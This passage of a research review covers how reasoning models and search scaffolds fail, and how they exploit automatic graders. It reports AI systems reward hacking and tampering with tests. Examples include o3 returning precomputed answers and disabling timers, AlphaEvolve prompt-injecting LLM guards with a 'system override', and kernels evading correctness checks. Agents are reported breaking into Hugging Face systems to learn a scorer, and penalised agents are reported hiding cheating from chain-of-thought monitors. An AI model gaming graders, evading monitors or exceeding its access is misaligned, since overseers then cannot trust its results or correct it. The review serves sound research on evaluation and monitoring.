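| A wrong path from the first move | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| One move that breaks the rules | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
| Drawings of the board that don't match the moves | −7.8 points | −11.7 points |
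| Two failed attempts, each followed by a return | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A wrong path hurt performance most on Bridges, although the paper's introduction gives that drop as about 11 points. Losing the correct beginning can't explain much of the effect, because the model did about as well without that beginning as with it.

More surprisingly, rule-breaking moves appeared in only 4% of the failed chains that Maniparambil and colleagues examined, but a single one could ruin a solution. They suggest that the model could repair a mismatched drawing by comparing it with the list of moves, whereas a board that broke the rules was still consistent with its own history, so nothing prompted the model to recheck it.

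Repeated reasoning appeared in 33% of failed chains, but inserting it did no measurable harm. This weakens the case that loops cause failures but doesn't settle it, because two extra rounds use few tokens, while 90 can use up the budget.

Premature commitment, defined as sticking with a provably wrong position for at least three steps, appeared in 32% of failed chains, far below the 89% that Chen and colleagues reported. The two studies used different definitions and different problems. The judge could also give each chain only three labels, and in 76% of cases it used one to note that the model had openly given up, which left at most two for anything else.

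Telling the model to plan ahead or backtrack didn't help on hard Bridges puzzles, where none of 11 prompts did significantly better than the original. An outside program that tracked the board and listed the remaining constraints raised the model's score from 40% to 50%, but that is only five more puzzles solved out of 50.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the best-known claim that learned in-context search breaks down. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four puzzles that they could make larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who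 may be left with whom. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, it often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its tokens without finding a correct one.

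Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed a general ability to solve problems, and many researchers disputed that. One reason for doubt is that the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^N − 1 moves with N disks, so a model's score can collapse even if it is equally accurate on every move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time and eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time. Constant accuracy isn't the whole explanation, however, because the first mistake would then come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

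The largest puzzles can also require answers longer than the token limit. If a move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks needs more than 80,000. This can't explain failures with eight disks, where the moves take only a few thousand tokens. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so failures at those sizes don't measure a model's ability. But Claude already failed with three pairs, which is a solvable case.

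In their strongest reply to such objections, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This is good evidence that the models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by hand. But it also suggests that the Tower of Hanoi result isn't mainly about search, since a player who has the procedure never has to choose between branches. A person with the same task would probably write a short program, which the test didn't allow for.

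The shrinking chains are harder to explain. A model might give up early because it expects to fail. DeepSeek V3.2 openly gave up on many TopoBench puzzles, but only after writing at least 22,000 tokens, so it doesn't show the same pattern.

Newer models decline in the same way on other puzzles. On TopoBench, GPT-5 mini solved 71% of the easy puzzles, 44% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. Between the easy and hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 58% to 10% and Gemini 3 Flash from 60% to 9%. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, and the scores on ARC-AGI-2 show how quickly such limits can move. A collapse at a particular puzzle size is therefore evidence about a particular model, and much more evidence would be needed to show that written search itself can't get past that size.

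### Longer problems and unfamiliar ones

Nearly all of these tests made problems harder or longer without making them unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues used competition problems of a common type. The Tower of Hanoi is one of the most famous puzzles, and adding a disk doesn't change its rules. TopoBench also keeps the same rules at every level, and its hard puzzles mainly need longer chains of deduction on somewhat larger boards. These results show how search gets worse as solutions get deeper, but they show little about how well it works on new kinds of problems.

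The River Crossing results come closest to answering that other question. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, going wrong after about four moves. The length of the solution can't explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude had rarely seen River Crossing with more than two pairs because the web has few examples. They couldn't check the training data, though, and River Crossing also offers more choices at each move than the Tower of Hanoi.

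Changing the notation also had a large effect. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote their puzzles as rows of numbers instead of symbols, without changing the puzzles or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 58% to 95% on Bridges, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 44% to 18% on Undead. The numbers may have helped on Bridges because each cell of the grid became a separate token. That wouldn't explain the fall on Undead, where a less familiar format may have been part of the problem.

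Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of the restart method on science questions, using a detector they had trained only on mathematics. The method raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the 4B model and 2.8 for the 8B model, but lowered it by 0.3 points for the 20B model and 1.3 for the 120B model.

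## Loopholes in automatic graders, found from outside and from inside

The models in those tests failed to find the right answer. A search can also fail by finding an answer that scores well but that nobody wanted. This happens when a grader accepts something its designer meant to exclude. A grader here is any program that scores answers, whether during a search, in training or in a test.

Both kinds of search find loopholes in automatic graders. A scaffold can find one by trying many candidates and keeping those that score well, even if no part of the system was directed at exploiting the grader. A reasoning model can write an exploit in a single run, possibly because its training on graded tasks rewarded similar behaviour.

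### Evolving programs against a score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far, a grader runs and scores the new versions, and the ones that score well become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

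In most of these experiments, the evolving programs were search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good shape, graph or set of numbers, and its score was that of the best object it found. A single call to the language model could therefore produce a program that tried millions of objects. If a flaw in the grader affects one object in a million, a million random tries have a 63% chance of hitting it, and these programs move towards higher scores rather than trying objects at random.

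Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such flaws. One case involved Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a counterexample. Computers usually store distances with limited precision, so the first grader accepted distances that were equal to many decimal places. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, recalls that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place, which would be obvious in a plot but made the differences in distance too small for the grader to detect.

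The revised grader divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Moving the points ten times closer together typically makes the error about ten times smaller but the divisor a hundred times smaller, so the score gets worse. With this grader, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew existed, but it found none with four.

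### A grader that errs on the low side

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the grader started with a sofa that filled the corridor and cut away every part that would leave the corridor on that path. If a grader checks the sofa only at separate moments, the sofa can pass through a wall between two checks. To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside throughout the movement. In a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve's sofa had a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimates of 1.7391 and 1.7699 for two earlier designs.

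*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran this check on the published path. The path was the same each time, but the volume the grader could certify depended on how finely it divided space and movement.

| Grid spacing | Largest movement per step | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.05 and 1° | 1.7701 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.05° | 1.7595 |
| 0.002 | 0.005 and 0.05° | 1.8179 |

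Larger steps leave more doubt about where the sofa was between them, so a conservative grader has to cut more away. At the loosest movement settings, the new record was almost indistinguishable from the old one, but the grader never counted volume that wasn't there. Underestimating is usually the safer error, because false positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn, as Stroebl and colleagues showed for unit tests.

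A strict grader can also give a search too little guidance. Another problem was to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. The grader could have counted the touching pairs, but the search worked better when the grader measured how far each pair was from touching, because the score then improved as the cylinders got closer. AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about 10^−23 in two hours. However, this kind of score rates near misses almost as highly as exact solutions, and rounding errors could have improved the scores of nearly parallel cylinders. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required all the contacts to lie within a limited region.

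Some graders contain no error but test too little. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the player covers an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the grader tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve reached the optimum for all of those, n + 2√n − 3 tiles, or 2,112 for the competition's grid (n = 2025). Georgiev and colleagues plotted the results of one program, which was optimal at only some of the other sizes. The selection process did not favour programs that also worked at those sizes.

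This shifts part of the mathematician's work from finding constructions to writing graders. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists the design of scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the jobs left to people.

### When the grader contains a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evolved programs could question a cheap language model. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct answer, lost 1 each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 for each question to an "oracle", a model given the function and told not to reveal it. The oracle sometimes revealed it by accident, for instance by naming the function while explaining how to tell whether it was periodic. The best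 programs ended up competing on how quickly they could get the oracle to do this.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, but the cheap model often answered harder questions incorrectly. The programs did better than ones that couldn't ask questions, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

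The other experiment used a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because the models playing the guards gave wrong answers to questions such as what they would answer if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs told the guards to drop their roles. One that asked a guard to answer as the truth-teller earned $98, and one that announced a system override suspending the guard's personality earned the full $110.

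A cautious grader is therefore not always safer. Here the grader marked down a correct solution, which gave the exploit an advantage it wouldn't have had with competent guards. The exploit came partly from the language model's reasoning about how to defeat the grader, not just from blind selection. In text it wrote during the search, the model identified the guards' poor comprehension as the problem and proposed a prompt injection, a message designed to override a model's instructions.

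### Sakana AI's fast kernels

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used a similar evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. In February 2025, it claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, run 10 to 100 times faster. The grader compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel.

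Sakana caught one exploit before the announcement but missed others. According to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it discarded some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and noticed that the system had found a way around the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had apologised and confirmed that a memory exploit let some kernels avoid the check. It also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

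*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, allows such an exploit. The grader runs the correct reference program before the generated kernel, so the kernel can reuse the reference's results instead of computing its own.

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster, and a few of these can badly distort an average. If 99 kernels run 1.5 times faster and one only appears to run 100 times faster, the average speedup is about 2.5 times.

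Several of the loopholes were in the tasks. Some tasks included operations that don't affect the result, so a kernel could skip them. Others had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them. If every correct output is smaller than the error the grader tolerates, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

The 1.49 figure comes from the revised system, so it isn't a direct correction of the original claim. The new grader tests each kernel with different starting values and several input configurations, measures its speed in more than one way, and covers the calculations used in training a network. Even so, some kernels lost their advantage on input sizes the search hadn't used, while those for a more complex image-recognition task kept theirs.

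Lange and colleagues also had language models screen the kernels before testing them on a chip. On small sets of 30 kernels, the screening models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. Screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for the calculations used to run a network. The models' mistakes did limited damage because every kernel that passed the screening still had to pass the hardware tests.

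Newer program searches also benefit from testing on cases that weren't used to select the programs. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Lasso, a statistical method, scoring them on speed and checking their accuracy. Their programs passed all 15 held-out cases, while those from an earlier system passed 13. Their method also trains a small model on the grader's scores during the search, so a loophole in the grader could affect which candidates the model proposes as well as which ones are selected.

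### The same exploit in a single run

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found a nearly identical exploit when OpenAI's o3 had to write one fast kernel. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how o3 wrote a function that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The function also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time.

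METR calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or the setup instead of solving the task. On other tasks, o3 changed the equality test so that any answer counted as correct, or replaced the grader with a function that always reported success.

The table gives the rates that *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports for RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research and engineering. The total also includes tasks with no reward hacking.

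| RE-Bench task | Runs with reward hacking | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a model-training script | 21 | 21 |
| Build a program that solves coding problems in Rust | 12 | 28 |
| Write a fast kernel | 6 | 24 |
| All tasks counted | 39 | 128 |

METR found that o3 exploited loopholes in the grader in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, METR's broader set of tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding.

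METR found the RE-Bench cases by examining unusually high scores and then checking every run on the affected tasks. On HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

### A habit that outlasts the grader

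METR's scores weren't used to train o3, so high scores in these tests couldn't have reinforced its behaviour. METR infers that o3 learned to exploit graders during training and continued to do so on similar tasks. The Rust task supports this inference, because o3 often wrote code to read answers that weren't there. The task had no such loophole, so the behaviour must have come from elsewhere. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

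As in Hubinger and colleagues' red door example, we can't tell from success in training whether a model learned to solve the problem or to satisfy the check. But METR had no access to o3's training, so its explanation is an inference.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain every case. After o3 planned its exploit for the fast kernel task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to the training-script task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended or not to cheat had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to exploit the grader. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of 20 runs included such a plan. METR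 notes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

People who took the same tests were paid for high scores, but METR knows of only one case of a person using this sort of exploit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

When a program search exploits a flaw in its grader, the programmer can fix the grader and rerun the search with the same generator. But a reasoning model that has learned to look for exploits will still tend to look for them in the next grader after one is fixed. METR suggests fixing the graders used in training whenever someone discovers an exploit, because penalising the model for getting caught may teach it to cheat less visibly.

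Held-out tests exposed the overfitted kernels, but they may be less useful against deliberate exploits. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems whose tests they could pass by writing the expected answers into the program or by editing the test files. A language model judge detected clear cases well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

### Counting runs that cheated

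The o3 results are from early 2025, but cheating still affected METR's measurements a year later. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks of which the model completes half. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using different ways of handling cheating, and didn't consider the estimates robust.

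Counting cheating differently can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model solves 40% of four-hour tasks properly, passes another 30% by cheating, and fails the rest. If cheating counts as success, the model completes 70% of these tasks and its time horizon is longer than four hours. If cheating counts as failure, it completes 40% and its horizon is shorter than four hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 57%, so the horizon is again longer than four hours.

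None of these treatments is clearly right. The first gives the model credit for fooling the grader. The second assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks properly. The third assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, although a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve.

A model that can run code or use the internet has more ways to reach its grader. NIST, the US standards agency, considers graders for these agents especially hard to protect.

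In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof checker such as Lean leaves far less room for such exploits, so a scaffold can try a huge number of candidates without collecting false positives. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, mentions that the Goedel-Prover system generated up to 25,600 proofs for its hardest problems. With weak unit tests, making only a handful of attempts was often best.

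The same checker can be used in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by having Lean check its proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Georgiev and colleagues later used AlphaProof to check a result that AlphaEvolve had discovered.

The problem concerned Kakeya sets in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around at a prime number p. Such a set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want it to have as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that the smallest set has at most

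p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

AlphaEvolve's grader had tested the construction only for particular primes, so the high score didn't prove the formula for all primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof then translated the proof into a form Lean could check.

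They couldn't repeat this in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalize. The formula was also only approximate, so they couldn't compare it with exact sizes. They had to check the proof by hand. Lean can check a proof only after a person or program has written it in Lean, which is easiest when Lean's library already contains the necessary mathematics.

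### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker only tests a program against its specification, which may omit part of what the user meant. Suppose a programmer wants a verified sorting program, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies that specification. To rule it out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

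Tan used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but closer analysis showed that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work after feedback from the verifier. On the refined set, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

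The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first score was false. The verifier checked the programs correctly, so the exploit came from the specifications. A model trained on the verifier's results learned the exploit from inside, but any scaffold using the same specifications would have accepted the same programs.

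Tan's own scaffold for Lean used the checker to guide a search. It broke a task into smaller goals and sent the checker's error messages back to the model, which then revised failed proofs. With the same underlying model, the pass rate on a pilot set rose from 46.2% with direct repair to 69.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of as few as 13 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On a larger benchmark, the scaffold solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks, but early results on a large cryptography project were weak.

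Better search does not correct a bad specification, and writing a good one can take a lot of work. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent result in advanced mathematics, a team of experts took a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

AI-written research mathematics now raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. Someone has to check the whole argument for each of those results, and a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement and definitions of each formalized result match the theorem in the manuscript.

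## What an inspector can see in each kind of search

A person can check a finished proof or program without knowing how a model found it, but when the result is wrong, someone usually wants to know where the search failed. They can look in the search log if a scaffold ran the search, or in the chain of thought if the model searched by itself.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that had to fix a small code repository so that its unit tests passed. In its chain of thought, the model noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard. It then wrote that it could "fudge" the result, and made a function called "verify" always return true, which passed the tests without solving the problem.

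Suppose a scaffold fails on the same task. It samples 200 patches (proposed changes to the code), runs the tests on each, and has a reward model rank those that pass. Five pass, but four of them make "verify" always return true, and only one is a genuine repair. The reward model gives the genuine repair 0.84 and one of the others 0.91, so the scaffold returns the wrong patch.

An inspector could ask five questions about either failure.

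| Question | Scaffold | Single chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidates did the search consider? | All 200 patches are in the log | Only the ideas that the model wrote down |
| Why did it choose this one? | It passed the tests and got the highest score | The model wrote that a real solution would be hard |
| What criterion did it apply? | Tests that a person can read, then a reward model that nobody can | Preferences learned in training, which nobody wrote down |
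| Is the record complete? | Yes for patches and scores, but not necessarily for the reasoning behind each patch | The chain alone can't show this |
| Can a person change the criterion? | Yes, by editing the tests or replacing the reward model | Only indirectly, through the prompt or more training |

### What a search log can settle

The genuine repair is on the log's list of patches, so the inspector can see that the generator produced it and the selection failed. If none of the 200 patches had been genuine, the inspector would look for the fault in the generator instead. The single chain contains only one finished patch and a remark that the alternative would be hard, so nobody can tell whether the model could have written the alternative.

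The inspector can also try a remedy on the stored patches, such as a new test that gives "verify" an invalid input it should reject. The four bad patches fail this test and the genuine one passes, so the scaffold would now return the right patch. Checking this takes no new calls to the generator. In a beam search or tree search, the stored candidates are useful only up to the first selection that the new test would change. Later candidates were built from the ones the old tests kept, so the program has to search again from that point.

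A log can be this exact because the program writes each entry automatically, and the entry doesn't affect the patch it describes. A chain of thought is both the record of the search and the means of carrying it out. The model writes what helps it continue, which may not be what an inspector needs. The text may not show which earlier idea the model is returning to, as in the puzzle traces without parent pointers.

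### Where the log stops

The log doesn't record why the bad patch scored 0.91 and the genuine one 0.84. The inspector can experiment, for instance by deleting the comments from the bad patch and scoring it again. If the score drops to 0.80, the comments had raised it. Each experiment reveals only one influence on one score, and a neural network's score may have thousands of influences. A language model that judges the patches, as in Land's ARC scaffold, can write out its reasons, but those reasons are also a chain of thought, so they raise the same doubts as any other.

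The log may also lack the generator's reasoning. In most recent scaffolds the generator is a reasoning model, so each of the 200 patches results from a learned search. If the program stores only the patches, the inspector can tell that four of them cheat, but not whether the generator cheated knowingly or misunderstood the task.

Even a programmer who wants to store the reasoning may be unable to, because developers often give outside users only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. A scaffold built on such a model could have a score for every branch but lack the reasoning behind most of them.

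A complete log can be too long for anyone to read. In their programming-contest pipeline, Samadi and colleagues generated about 7.3 billion tokens of candidate programs. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 42 years to read them without a break. So an inspector has to sort the candidates, group similar ones, or have another model pick out the suspicious ones. If that model wrongly flags 1% of honest programs, it will raise about 100 false alarms in a log of 10,000 honest programs.

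### Catching a cheat from its reasoning

Baker and colleagues measured how much an agent's chain of thought helps an inspector. The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time and was still in training. The inspector was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, prompted to look for signs that the agent had bypassed the tests. One version of the inspector received only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also received the agent's reasoning.

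During training, the agent discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Both exploits leave a recognizable line of code, so the researchers could find every case with a text search and compare the monitors' findings with the results.

| What the monitor saw | Caught early exits | Caught skipped tests | Caught both kinds, overall | Precision |
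|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Giving the monitor the reasoning reduced the share of exploits it missed from 40% to 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of the two exploits. It understates how often the monitor was right, because its task was to flag any kind of cheating and some of its other flags may have been correct.

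These rates apply to two crude exploits, which a text search can find without a monitor. The monitor also flagged subtler exploits that worked on single tasks. Baker and colleagues found few that it had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically, and nobody can calculate a detection rate for undiscovered exploits.

Baker and colleagues argue that a model may write down a plan to cheat because doing so makes it more likely to carry the plan out. After "let me try to skip some of the unit tests", code that skips the tests is a more likely continuation than a real fix. If the exploit earns a reward, training strengthens the whole sequence, including the plan. The plan will probably be in ordinary language because the model first learned from human text.

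### What happened when training penalized the reasoning

A developer who can read such plans might be tempted to train the model to stop writing them. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent. They let it edit the tests, though the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if all the tests passed with the agent's edits but at least one failed once they undid those edits. The monitor now saw only the agent's reasoning.

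When the agent's reward depended only on the tests, it learned to cheat and said so in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another agent that earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious. This agent cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Its reasoning looked like an ordinary plan for fixing the code, even when it went on to change a test.

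When a monitor stops raising alarms, the agent may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped writing about it, and an inspector can't tell which from the monitor alone. Baker and colleagues could tell only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating independently.

They also used the monitor as a verifier in a simple scaffold, which drew solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalized agent again did better than the ordinary agent, producing more genuine solutions without cheating more. From about a quarter of the way through, a growing share of its accepted solutions involved cheating, while the ordinary agent's share stayed at the same low level. But by the middle of training, the ordinary agent often produced no solution that the monitor accepted. If the monitor accepts 2% of an agent's solutions, it will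 reject all 32 about 52% of the time.

The criterion's effect therefore depended on where the researchers applied it. Using it as an outside filter left some tasks without an answer, which anyone can see, whereas including it in the training reward produced answers that all looked clean, though some were not.

This also complicates an older argument for scoring each step of a model's reasoning. Many researchers considered step-by-step scoring safer than rewarding only the final answer, because it favours right answers reached for the right reasons. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping some reward for outcomes alone, so that the model can write its reasoning freely. A process reward model that only guides a beam search doesn't create the problem, because it leaves the generator unchanged. Baker and colleagues suspect that weaker pressures could create a similar problem over time, such as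 penalising long chains or repairing only the loopholes that the monitor finds, which leaves the agent free to learn the ones it misses.

### Reasons left out and reasons nobody can read

A monitor can fail because the chain doesn't contain the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. Researchers call the first a lack of faithfulness and the second a lack of legibility.

In the strict sense, a chain of thought is faithful if it represents the whole process that produced the answer. Baker and colleagues consider this standard impossible, because only the full set of a network's internal states could meet it. They instead call a chain faithful with respect to a property v of the output, such as whether a patch cheats, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting v. A chain is legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can use the information. For example,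 a chain in French can be faithful but illegible to a monitor that can process only English.

If a monitor predicts v accurately, the chain must be both faithful and legible to that monitor. If it fails but another monitor succeeds, the chain is faithful but illegible to the first. If every monitor fails, we can't tell whether the chain is unfaithful or illegible, because a better monitor might still succeed.

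*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model. A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, agrees that chains don't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but argues that people draw much broader conclusions from this than it supports. The two positions partly concern different uses of a chain. A chain would have to be nearly complete to explain why a network preferred one patch over another, but it only has to mention the plan for an inspector to catch the patch to "verify".

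A chain can also contain reasoning that had little effect on the answer, like the deeper lines of play in the four-in-a-row experiments. An inspector who assumed those lines shaped the models' moves would have overestimated how far ahead the models planned.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and other outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of it in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

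- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the question. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of why the answer changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solution paths, which experts list beforehand. The monitor has to identify the path the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property that can be measured reliably, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it.

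The process tests come closest to checking which branch of a search led to the answer. In the coding example, an inspector can use only an outcome-property test, because the patch shows what the model did but no expert has listed every way to repair the code.

OpenAI's charts use a score called G-mean², usually defined as the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

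In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warns that two runs are little evidence and that much larger runs might reduce it. The exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

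OpenAI also trained a series of models with up to a 100-fold difference in pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so less of its reasoning has to appear in the text. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed from the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

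One of the experiments gives direct evidence that a chain can leave out something that mattered. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The model could still see its original reasoning, and it wrote a new chain before replying. Monitors that read the new chain predicted more accurately, especially when the original reasoning had been brief. Monitors improved less when they read only the reply.

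At least some of the new text must have contained relevant information that the monitor hadn't found in the original chain, even if the model might have invented some of its reasons afterwards. The researchers scored the monitor against facts they already knew, and invented reasons wouldn't have made its predictions more accurate on average. An inspector needs to ask follow-up questions only when something looks wrong, so they add little work. An inspector can't question a scaffold's log, but can question its generator if the program has kept each call's context.

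### Can a model control what it writes?

A chain's value as evidence depends partly on whether the model could have written something else. An inspector learns more from a chain if the model can't avoid writing out its reasoning than if it can choose what to reveal.

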